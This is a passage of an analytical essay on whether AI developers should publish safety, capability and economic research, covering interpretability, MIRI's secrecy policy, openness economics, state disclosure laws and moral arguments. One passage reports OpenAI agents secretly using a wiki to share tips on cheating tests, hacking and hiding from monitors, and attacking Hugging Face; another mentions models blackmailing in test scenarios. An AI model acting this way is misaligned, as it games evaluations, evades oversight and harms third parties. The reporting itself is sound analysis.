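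The pattern has continued in 2026. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models' knowledge scores correlated with success at ordinary tasks (+0.60) but not consistently with safety. More knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour), though the correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a set of human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on avoiding harm.

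These figures deserve some caution because the measurements behind them are poor. On one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) scored the questions from each of five benchmarks with the scoring methods of all five, and found that changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the questions.

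Still, the newer studies make it hard to believe that safe behaviour comes automatically with capability, so they support funding safety research separately. They don't show that safety findings are harmless to share, because they all measure whether capability improves safety. A publisher needs to know whether a safety technique could make models more capable, and RLHF shows that this can happen.

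### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Evidence about risk also overlaps with evidence about capability, because testing what harm a model could do also tests what it can do. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reported how Gemini 2.5 Pro performed in tests related to weapons, cyberattacks, deception and machine-learning research. The model stayed below every danger threshold Google had set. In the research tests, it scored below human experts on average, but in two cases its best attempt beat the best solution an expert had written.

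A regulator can read that result as an early sign that AI might speed up its own development. Competitors can use it to gauge how good Google's model is, but they don't learn how to build one, so the result has little value as a capability finding.

Publishing all the test questions carries a risk, because a developer can train a model on them, either to improve the ability they test or to make the model pass without becoming any safer. The MASK benchmark has 1,000 public examples and 500 private ones, which are used to check whether a model has merely learned the public ones. A developer can also hold back some questions from tests for dangerous capabilities and still publish the scores.

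### The debate over interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained model arrives at its answers. Their findings may help people catch a model deceiving them, but they may also help make models more capable, since engineers who understand a machine can usually improve it.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways interpretability could raise capability. It might directly yield a better design, give other researchers the idea for one, or provide tools that make every experiment quicker. They knew of no example of the first. They had two examples of the second, H3 and Hyena, which are architectures meant to handle long texts with less computation. As the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes, the designers of both credited Anthropic's published analysis of the parts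 of a language model that spot a repeated pattern and continue it as an inspiration.

According to the case study, these two papers would probably not bring AGI much closer, and a commenter in the same discussion thought they should hardly change anyone's mind. By contrast, Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the close study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, with "numerous fundamental improvements". He sees this as a reason to do more such work, and wants researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models. Anyone worried about capability would see the same improvements as a reason for caution.

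Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability becomes useful for safety and for capability at about the same rate. If so, it has been mostly harmless only because it wasn't yet good enough to help much with either. They advised researchers to show findings with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and to publish the rest widely. A basic insight into how neural networks work would call for more care than another example of a known mechanism.

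The researchers they consulted disagreed. Stephen Casper noted that many techniques for making models easier to interpret also make them perform worse, so a rival would gain little from those techniques. Neel Nanda thought that researchers should worry mainly about which projects they choose, and that trying to trace every indirect effect of a paper would paralyse the field. Nate Soares said that, if he could, he would have a large community share its results internally and keep them from everyone else.

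### Non-disclosure by default

Soares had already helped introduce a stricter policy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did theoretical research on making advanced AI safe. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

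MIRI explained the risk with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the error in a calculation by computing upper and lower bounds. It makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so it would be best to spread a safety result like that as widely as possible. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but it was central to discovering the methods that do. MIRI couldn't tell which example its own results would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

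Its second reason was that some of the researchers reported shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They said they could think more freely in closed sessions, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room.

But secrecy cuts researchers off from criticism and help. MIRI itself expected to get less feedback from outside scientists, to find it harder to recruit and raise money, and to lose the benefit of speeding up other people's work. Others might also waste effort rediscovering what it already knew. Hobbhahn and Chan add that researchers who know they will publish take more care to check and explain their results.

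MIRI accepted this drawback partly because few outsiders were using its work anyway, but that reasoning was specific to MIRI. A developer's working method for monitoring its models has dozens of potential users, and it may contain a mistake that only an outsider would notice. An unnoticed mistake in a safety method is more dangerous than one in most research, because people will rely on the method when they decide whether to release a model.

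MIRI also conceded that its main worry matters less as AGI approaches. If existing methods are already close to AGI, a new theory has little time to contribute to more powerful systems, and it would mostly be used directly to make current systems safe. This argument is stronger in December 2026 than it was in 2018.

### A test for publishing

All these cases turn on how much a finding adds to safety, how much it adds to capability, and how far each effect depends on publication. A developer can put them into one comparison. Let S be the good the finding could do through safety, and C the harm it could do through added capability. Let a be the share of S that would be lost without publication, and b the share of C that would be avoided without it. On these grounds the developer should publish if

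a × S > b × C

Suppose a deception detector also speeds up training, with S = 10 and C = 8. If competitors would soon discover the speed-up anyway but wouldn't build the detector, a might be 0.8 and b 0.25. Publishing would then do 8 units of good and 2 of harm. If the developer could secure most of the safety benefit by using the detector privately, and nobody else was close to discovering the speed-up, a might be 0.2 and b 0.75. Publishing would then do 2 units of good and 6 of harm, so the developer should keep the finding to itself, even though S and C haven't changed.

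Findings about social and economic effects pass easily, because C is close to zero and the knowledge does little good until other people have it. Most test results also pass easily, as long as they don't show an attacker what to do. A pure capability finding fails because S is zero, unless it has other benefits. For RLHF, Christiano and his critics had estimates of C that differed severalfold, and b may have been small whoever was right.

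A developer can also divide a finding and apply the test to each part. Krakovna suggested releasing the code that defines an AI system's goal and withholding the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders could then judge the goal without being able to build the system.

Nobody can measure S and C precisely, and for basic research the estimates may be little better than guesses. Delay helps with this uncertainty because a developer can still publish a withheld finding later, whereas publication can't be undone. But if a developer publishes a safety method a year late, the method protects nobody else's models during that year, and other researchers can't look for its faults.

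## Why developers publish and why they withhold

A finding can pass this test yet remain secret, because the developer that paid for it may lose money by publishing. This is the conflict Arrow saw between making full use of existing findings and rewarding companies for new ones.

Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1942 about the trade-off between making the best use of existing knowledge, which economists call static efficiency, and producing new knowledge at a good rate, which they call dynamic efficiency. Secrecy harms static efficiency, but the profits it protects can pay for new discoveries.

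Suppose a faster way of training models costs $10 million to develop. It is worth $12 million to a developer that has it alone, or $4 million to each of five developers if they all have it. A developer that keeps the method secret makes a profit of $2 million. If it published, the five would gain a total of $20 million, $8 million more than under secrecy. But a developer that knew in advance it would have to publish would expect to spend $10 million and get back $4 million, so it would not develop the method.

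### Reasons to publish anyway

The example leaves out several ways to profit from research without keeping it secret. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) collects them from the economic literature.

A company that does original research keeps its staff skilled enough to understand and use what others discover. Economists call this absorptive capacity, and a company doesn't lose it by publishing. The company also gets a head start, because rivals need time and effort to copy even a fully explained idea. During that time it can use its knowledge to make money, for example by investing in an industry the discovery is about to change.

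A company can profit from a finding that its competitors also use if it owns something the finding makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Its competitors may copy the technique, but the company still profits from its own deposits. A developer with far more computing power than its rivals gains the most from a method that makes better use of it, even if everyone has the method.

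Finally, publishing helps developers recruit. Researchers build a reputation by publishing and speaking at conferences, so they prefer employers that let them. Bostrom thinks this matters most to the best young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A company that wants to hire them therefore has a selfish reason to give up trade secrecy, although it can still patent what it publishes.

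If the head start on the training method is worth 5 and easier recruitment is worth 2, the developer that publishes gets back 11 for the 10 it puts in. It would then do the research even if it were required to publish.

Companies also have commercial reasons to release whole models. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) calls these motives "strategic market openness" and applies the term to firms such as Meta. Meta reportedly planned capital spending on AI of $60 billion to $65 billion, and it let others use its LLaMA models largely without a fee. Foster sees this as part of the competition for technological leadership. He also discusses critics who call such releases "open washing" that strengthens the leading firms.

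These motives don't apply equally to every kind of finding. A developer gets no useful head start by being first to announce that its own model helps with a dangerous task. It may win some credit with researchers for honesty, but it may also lose customers. Commercial motives alone will therefore tend to produce more papers on methods than on a company's own failures.

### One developer's choice and a rule for all

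Bostrom distinguishes a general rule that pushes every developer towards openness, such as a law or professional norm, from one developer's decision to publish more than is good for its profits.

A general rule would reduce what every developer can expect to earn from research, so they may spend less on it. But they would also waste less effort rediscovering one another's results, and if the rule covered patents too, they would save the cost of negotiating over them. Bostrom couldn't say which effect would be larger in general. He thought that slightly slower progress might be worth accepting because more people would use each result, but that a large slowdown would probably outweigh this benefit.

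Bostrom thought openness by a single developer was more likely to speed up progress, because its rivals keep their own reasons to invest. But he found an exception in a 2003 model by the economist Saint-Paul, in which free results can crowd out so much commercial research that growth falls.

In his analysis of the single developer, Bostrom also assumes that the money it gives up would otherwise have been spent on consumption with no effect on technology. This is a poor description of today's developers, though it might be true of a wealthy donor. Developers now put much of their revenue back into computing power and research, so one that gives up revenue by publishing may have less to spend on its next finding.

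Bostrom also judged that faster AI progress would be good for society in the short and medium term, and his worries about racing concerned the long term. Nine years later, that long term may have arrived, and Amodei wants the leading developers to slow down. For capability findings, the loss of some future research may now count for or against openness, depending on whether faster progress is welcome, but for safety findings it counts only against openness.

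### How a developer responds to an openness rule

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically how a profit-seeking developer would respond to a general rule on openness. The paper covers the release of models, including code and data, but a developer deciding whether to release findings has similar incentives.

In their model, a developer chooses how open to make a general-purpose AI system, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company adapts the system to a particular use, and the two share the revenue. The more open the system is, the less the developer can charge for it and the more it relies on a good reputation for its reward. A regulator sets a minimum level of openness, θ, and a penalty, p, for falling short. The developer keeps the system closed and pays the penalty if

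p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here α₀ is the system's original performance and α₁ is its performance after the second company improves it. The value of α₁ also determines the revenue. The developer's share of the revenue from a closed system is δ, the value of the reputation the developer gains from openness is ε, and the cost of running the system is c. The penalty has to be larger if the regulator demands more openness or the system earns more.

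Suppose a system earns 100, of which the developer keeps 90 if the system is closed. Full openness would bring the developer a reputation worth 10 but cost 100 in documentation and safety work, and partial openness would bring and cost proportionately less. Running costs and later improvements are negligible. If the regulator demands openness of 0.3, the developer would earn 3 from reputation and 63 from sales and pay 30 in costs, leaving 36. That is 54 less than it makes now, so it would open the system only if the penalty for refusing were above 54. If the penalty were smaller, it would pay the penalty and keep the system closed. If the regulator demands 0.6, the developer would lose 18 by complying, and with a penalty above 90 it would also lose money by staying closed, so it would withdraw the system.

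Qiu and colleagues found that openness rules work better for weak systems. A developer with a weak system gives up little revenue by opening it and benefits when another company improves it, so a well-chosen rule can leave both better off. With strong systems, a rule can at best shift money from the developer to the companies that build on its work. The model has only two companies and leaves out safety risks, so it can't show whether openness is wise. But if the same logic applies to research findings, regulators will have the most trouble with the developers that hold the most valuable knowledge.

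### Other ways to pay for open findings

Governments can pay for research in advance and make publication a condition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and then released its weights, data and training code. California is planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster at the University of California that will serve startups and researchers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It would make research cheaper for people outside the large companies, though it would not pay their salaries. The global safety funds that scientists proposed in Venice in 2024 would be much larger.

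A prize pays only for success. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, offers $1 million for the solution to each of its Millennium Prize Problems and requires the winner to publish. A sponsor could offer a similar prize for a deception detector that reaches a stated accuracy. The sponsor would need to specify the result in advance, which is easier for a detector than for the unpredictable basic results that Nelson wanted in the public domain. Researchers who failed would also have to cover their own costs, so a prize worth exactly what the research costs would attract few of them.

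Philanthropists can fund work that has no paying customer and no clear endpoint. Bostrom thought a donor who wanted faster progress would probably do better to fund open research than proprietary research, at least for theory and for methods that don't compete directly with a commercial product.

None of this money pays for the findings that only a developer can make. A university with a generous grant still can't study how an unreleased model behaves unless the developer gives it access. The public depends on the developer to publish such findings, either by choice or because a law requires it.

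### The retreat from publishing

When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has since become more secretive. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists said that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. Sources told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, which produces text or images.

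DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. A six-month embargo is compatible with that commitment, because everyone still gets the finding eventually. But it also gives the company a head start, and six months is a long time in AI.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Schumpeter's argument gives little support to this kind of secrecy, because a company that hides a weakness profits from its customers' ignorance rather than from an invention such as a new training method.

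Bostrom's account of recruitment implies that DeepMind should have lost some researchers because of the new rules. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where AI researchers and engineers work. DeepMind's share of the research and advanced-engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, its ratio of such hires to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in mid-2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed.

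The new publication rules may have led people to leave Google, but the evidence is weak. The worldwide decline covers more than three years, and the reports of new rules came about two years into it. Current and former staff also mentioned low morale, cash offers from rivals and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Of the people who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three compete directly with Google, and people who mainly wanted freedom to publish would have had better reason to choose a university.

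The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest measure of what companies disclose, scores them out of 100 on subjects such as training data, risk and economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral's from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

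The fall in the average score exaggerates the change, because the researchers revised their criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The rankings of the six companies in all three editions are better evidence. Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Some omissions are also clear without any scoring, since Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and Google was late with its documents on Gemini 2.5.

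Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. It doesn't measure how much research they publish, so a company could publish a hundred good papers on safety methods and still score badly. For six of the companies, including Anthropic, the researchers prepared the reports themselves and may have missed something that a company would have pointed out.

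### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

Research on jobs and wages carries almost none of the risks that could justify withholding a capability finding. But in December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing economic research that put AI in a bad light, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) also covers the dispute.

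An economist who had worked with OpenAI made a similar complaint anonymously. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, had said when he left in October 2024 that OpenAI's high profile made it "hard for me to publish on all the topics" he cared about. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who is known for damage control. This put the research under an executive whose job includes protecting the company's reputation, though it doesn't prove interference.

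OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji and that the work covered possible disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that he didn't want to avoid hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI has to take responsibility for the results of putting AI into the world. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish. His message is consistent with either side's account, because a company might delay a paper either to solve the problem first or to hide it.

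OpenAI has since published more economic research. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (OpenAI, 2026), published in April, covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs. Morningstar reported that the study put 18% of jobs at "relatively higher risk" in the near term and presented this as a reply to gloomier forecasts. That is about 27 million jobs, so the company is clearly willing to publish some unwelcome numbers. In June, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme that lets selected outside economists study the effects of AI with its data and tools, subject to review processes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, written with the freelance marketplace Upwork and published in November, reports shifting demand for freelance work and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

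These publications can't settle the dispute, because the accusation concerns papers that outsiders have never seen. Suppose a team finishes ten equally good studies, five with favourable findings about AI and five with unfavourable ones. If the company publishes all five favourable studies and two of the others, 71% of the published studies will be favourable, compared with 50% of all the studies. Readers would be misled even if every published study were correct. To rule this out, outsiders would need a list of all the studies the team had begun, including those it never published.

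### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei believes that competition can also make developers more responsible. In his November 2026 essay, he describes a "Race to the Top" on safety, which he has made part of Anthropic's strategy. Once Anthropic publishes a safety technique, other companies can adopt it. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pressures competitors to match those practices, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

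Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He sees similar effects among customers and in the media. He also concedes that Anthropic has more of this influence when it leads the field, and that leading speeds up AI.

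Attracting recruits or customers could plausibly make the deception detector worth using. In the earlier example, each developer would gain 3 from using it but lose 4 in sales, so none used it. If using it also attracted recruits or customers worth 2, each developer would come out 1 ahead.

Competitors do copy published safety work, as they did with RLHF, but RLHF is weak evidence for a Race to the Top. Most of them adopted it after ChatGPT had shown its commercial value, and they needed no pressure from recruits to copy something that improved their products. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company is a better example because it brings a developer little direct profit. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI has since begun its own version. But the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from the same month, also encouraged such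 steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government.

Anthropic's success in hiring is at least consistent with the claim. According to Zeki, in 2025 it hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Some of those people surely joined because of its safety practices, while others were drawn by the shares it offered.

Other evidence counts against Amodei's view. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that an outside review had found the leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. If recruits and customers strongly rewarded disclosure, the companies' transparency scores should have become more alike, but they range from 14 to 95. Stanford HAI's researchers concluded that transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than industry-wide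 incentives.

Developers seem most likely to join a Race to the Top on practices that are easy for recruits to see and for rivals to copy. There is little sign that they compete to make disclosures that would embarrass them.

### What state laws require

American states have begun to require some disclosures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments the governor signed in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In both states, the most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

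According to Latham & Watkins, another law firm, California requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments, including what outside evaluators did. New York's rules are similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that documents that developers already publish with new models can satisfy the requirement there if they contain the necessary items.

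Much of the most useful information goes only to the state. Large developers must send New York's financial regulator a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Davis Polk. In California the public won't see individual incident reports, but Fisher Phillips notes that the state's Office of Emergency Services must start issuing anonymised annual reports by January 2027.

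| Information | Who gets it under the two laws |
| --- | --- |
| How the developer manages catastrophic risk | Everyone |
| Summaries of risk assessments for released models | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Risks from models in internal use | The state |
| Serious safety incidents | The state; in California, the public gets anonymised annual reports |
| Safety methods, training methods and economic research | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to publish |

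The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also allows developers to redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Readers will therefore usually know that something is missing, unlike with an unpublished study of jobs.

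The penalties are small for companies of this size. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a developer that would lose more than the fine by disclosing would pay it instead. A real developer would also have to consider the bad publicity.

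These laws do little to weaken the incentive to innovate, because they mostly cover evidence about risk, and no developer funds its next model by selling the results of its danger tests. But they also give developers a reason to look less hard for risks, since they have to publish what they find. Each large developer also writes its own framework, so it has a good deal of say over which tests it runs, and therefore what it has to report.

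Outside auditors could notice a missing test. An earlier version of California's bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois's law, SB 315, is similar to those of California and New York and takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

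## The case for making findings freely available

State laws let developers decide whether to share their safety methods, training methods and economic research. The economics of public goods shows that many people would gain if developers shared them, but not that they ought to. There are at least five moral arguments that they should. Each covers different kinds of findings, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

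### An easy rescue

Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins a pair of shoes. The philosopher Peter Singer made this example famous in an essay on famine relief. A similar argument applies to a developer that knows how to prevent a harm and keeps quiet:

1. Anyone who can prevent serious harm to others at little cost to themselves ought to do so.
2. A developer can prevent serious harm by publishing a protective finding, such as a way to detect deception in AI models.
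3. Publishing costs the developer little, because copying a finding is free.
4. So the developer ought to publish it.

Few people reject such a mild principle about rescue, although many legal systems don't enforce it. A developer also has less excuse than most bystanders, because it is often the only one that can share its secret finding, while a swimmer on a crowded beach can hope that somebody else will attempt the rescue.

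It is less certain that publication prevents harm. A published detector protects people only if other developers use it, and in the earlier example they didn't, because they would have lost more in sales than they gained. The argument is strongest for findings that others would act on at once, such as evidence that a monitoring method several companies rely on misses a common kind of failure.

The main objection is that a developer that publishes its findings may lose its lead, even though copying them is free. How much it would lose depends on how much of that lead comes from secret techniques. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how much of each model's score on a broad test came from training compute, from techniques shared across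 the field and from techniques particular to one developer. For the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Technique mattered much more among smaller models, and some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others.

Secret techniques therefore seem to be worth less to a developer at the frontier than to a company that sells small, cheap models. The models in the study are now old, and its figures are about techniques that make models more capable. A developer probably gives up even less by publishing a finding that only makes models safer, unless customers choose that developer's models for their safety.

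Publishing will sometimes still cost the developer a lot. Suppose it would spare the public harm worth 40 but cost the developer 30 in lost sales. Publishing would do more good than harm, but it would not be an easy rescue, and the developer could reasonably ask those who benefit to share the cost.

A general duty to share findings could also discourage future research. The possibility of having to rescue someone doesn't deter people from learning to swim, but a developer that had to give away every protective finding might look for fewer of them, which is the conflict Arrow described. The argument is therefore strongest for findings that a developer would have made anyway for its own use.

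The case for free availability covers safety findings and any evidence about risk that would serve as a warning. A capability finding might also save lives, for instance by speeding up medical research, but getting from the finding to a cure takes many further steps, and the same finding may do harm in the meantime.

### What developers owe the people they put at risk

A factory that discharges chemicals into a river can't refuse to tell the people downstream on the grounds that the news would hurt sales. Because the factory created the danger, it has a stronger duty than a passer-by at a pond, and the duty doesn't disappear when the cost is high. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

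1. Whoever exposes people to a serious risk owes them the evidence about it.
2. Developers of advanced AI expose the public to serious risks.
3. Developers hold much of the evidence about these risks, and the public can't get it elsewhere.
4. So developers ought to publish that evidence.

Similarly, a doctor must explain the risks of an operation before performing it, and the patient can refuse. Nobody can individually refuse to live in a world with advanced AI, but people can refuse collectively by voting for stricter laws, and they need the evidence to decide whether to. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), an official interpretation of the human right to science, recommends that the risks of controversial technologies "be made public" so that society can deliberate and decide whether to accept them.

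An incident in 2026 showed that AI agents can affect outsiders and that developers may know about it long before the public does. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents OpenAI was evaluating spent about two months using a little-used programming wiki as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating in their tests, hacking, and hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup page.

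OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and said that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Independent researchers could reconstruct the incident because the agents had used a public website, but outsiders can't do this when an incident stays on a company's own servers.

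The risk to third parties is real. Cheating tips on an obscure wiki are only a nuisance, but in July another group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

When a regulator receives evidence on the public's behalf, the public may still not learn of it. A regulator can hire people who understand the evidence, demand documents that a developer would rather not show, and keep dangerous details from attackers. In the wiki case, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when, and the public heard about the incident from journalists. Two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said that the company had refused to answer. A report to the Commission does little for Americans, or for people in the many countries whose governments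 receive nothing.

Brundage et al. (2026) point out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, food supply chains or company accounts. Company accounts are a useful comparison because regulators read them, but listed companies must also publish them so that investors, who bear the risk, can see the figures.

The objection holds for some details. The public needs to know that a model gave real help with a weapons task, but not what help it gave. If a regulator is competent and independent and reports its findings openly, the developer can share more of the details with the regulator instead of publishing them.

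People at risk also need the unfavourable evidence. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that companies publish a review of the evidence about how much catastrophic risk they pose now and in the near future. A safety case, by contrast, presents only the company's argument that its system is safe enough.

This argument supports publishing evidence about risk. It also supports publishing economic findings, to the extent that AI threatens people's livelihoods. It gives little support to publishing capability findings, because a developer can tell people that its model can write malicious software without telling them how it trained the model.

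### The norms of science and the right to share in it

Another argument begins with how science works:

1. Science corrects its mistakes only if researchers can examine one another's results.
2. Developers' findings about advanced AI are scientific results, and people rely on them as such.
3. Everyone has a right to share in scientific knowledge.
4. So developers ought to publish their findings.

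*The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942), the classic account of scientists' norms, includes one that the sociologist Robert Merton called "communism", meaning common ownership. He argued that a discovery depends on the work of many people, living and dead, so it belongs to the community, and the discoverer can claim only recognition. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of this norm. His example was the scientist Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished. Although Cavendish had nothing to gain from his silence, the novelist Aldous Huxley wrote that such a man seems "selfish and anti-social".

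Merton was describing what scientists believe, which doesn't prove them right, but he also explained what openness does for science. He thought fraud was very rare in science because other experts check scientists' work, and he saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually honest. He warned that this control weakens when scientists address the general public, who often can't tell a genuine claim from a spurious one.

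Merton's confidence that fraud is rare in science looks dated after decades of scandals and published results that nobody could reproduce. But if mistakes survive in published work, they are even more likely to survive in work that no outsider sees. His warning about lay audiences applies well to AI companies, because most of the people a company tells that its model is safe can't check the claim.

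A developer could reply that it does engineering for profit and never agreed to the norms of science. That reply is fair for a training method but less convincing for a claim that a model is safe, because the company then wants people to trust its claim as they would trust science, without the checking that justifies that trust.

#### The right in Article 15

International law gives some support to the claim that everyone has a right to share in science. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. In a 2020 comment, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights counts knowledge itself among these benefits, alongside products such as vaccines. It also interprets the right to include taking part in science, and calls secrecy "in principle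 contrary to the integrity of science".

The committee is more cautious about companies. It wants the public to have access to findings that governments pay for, but it accepts private research and sees patents as a useful incentive. For private findings, it asks governments to balance intellectual property against open access. Governments may also limit the right if the limits are based in law and proportionate to a legitimate aim. On AI, it recommends laws that require companies, especially big technology companies, to check their own effects on human rights.

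The duties fall on governments, so the right gives people a claim against their state rather than directly against OpenAI. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the comment isn't binding and that its influence depends on whether people regard it as legitimate. The United States, where most leading developers are based, has signed the Covenant but not ratified it.

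Article 15 also recognises everyone's right to benefit from the protection of the "moral and material interests" resulting from scientific work they have authored. The committee's *General Comment No. 17* (2006) rules out using this right to defend a developer's secrets, because it defines authors as people, alone or in groups, and does not treat a company's intellectual property as a human right.

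These interests are also modest. The moral interest is in receiving credit for the work and preventing others from distorting it. The material interest is in earning enough for an adequate standard of living, which even a single payment could provide. A researcher who earns a good salary and is named on the paper has both interests met, even if everyone can read it for free.

Authors' interests may even favour publication. According to the 2020 comment, scientists have a right in principle to publish their results, and contractual restrictions on that right must be reasonable and consistent with the public interest. The DeepMind scientists who complained about stricter vetting could therefore cite the committee's reading more easily than their employer could.

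Companies can still defend trade secrets as a way to pay for research. The committee suggests "market entry rewards", a kind of prize, as an alternative.

The argument from science applies to every kind of finding, including those about capabilities, because all findings are knowledge and can contain errors. That breadth is a weakness, since it gives no reason to treat a method for detecting deception differently from a method for building a more dangerous model. The committee endorses precaution where a technology might cause unacceptable harm, although it notes that applying precaution to research itself is controversial. The argument is best understood as putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold a finding.

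### The debt to public knowledge

Developers didn't start from nothing, and some people think that they should give something back:

1. Developers built advanced AI on published research and on text written by the public.
2. People who profit from a common resource owe something in return.
3. What developers owe in return is their findings.
4. So developers ought to publish their findings.

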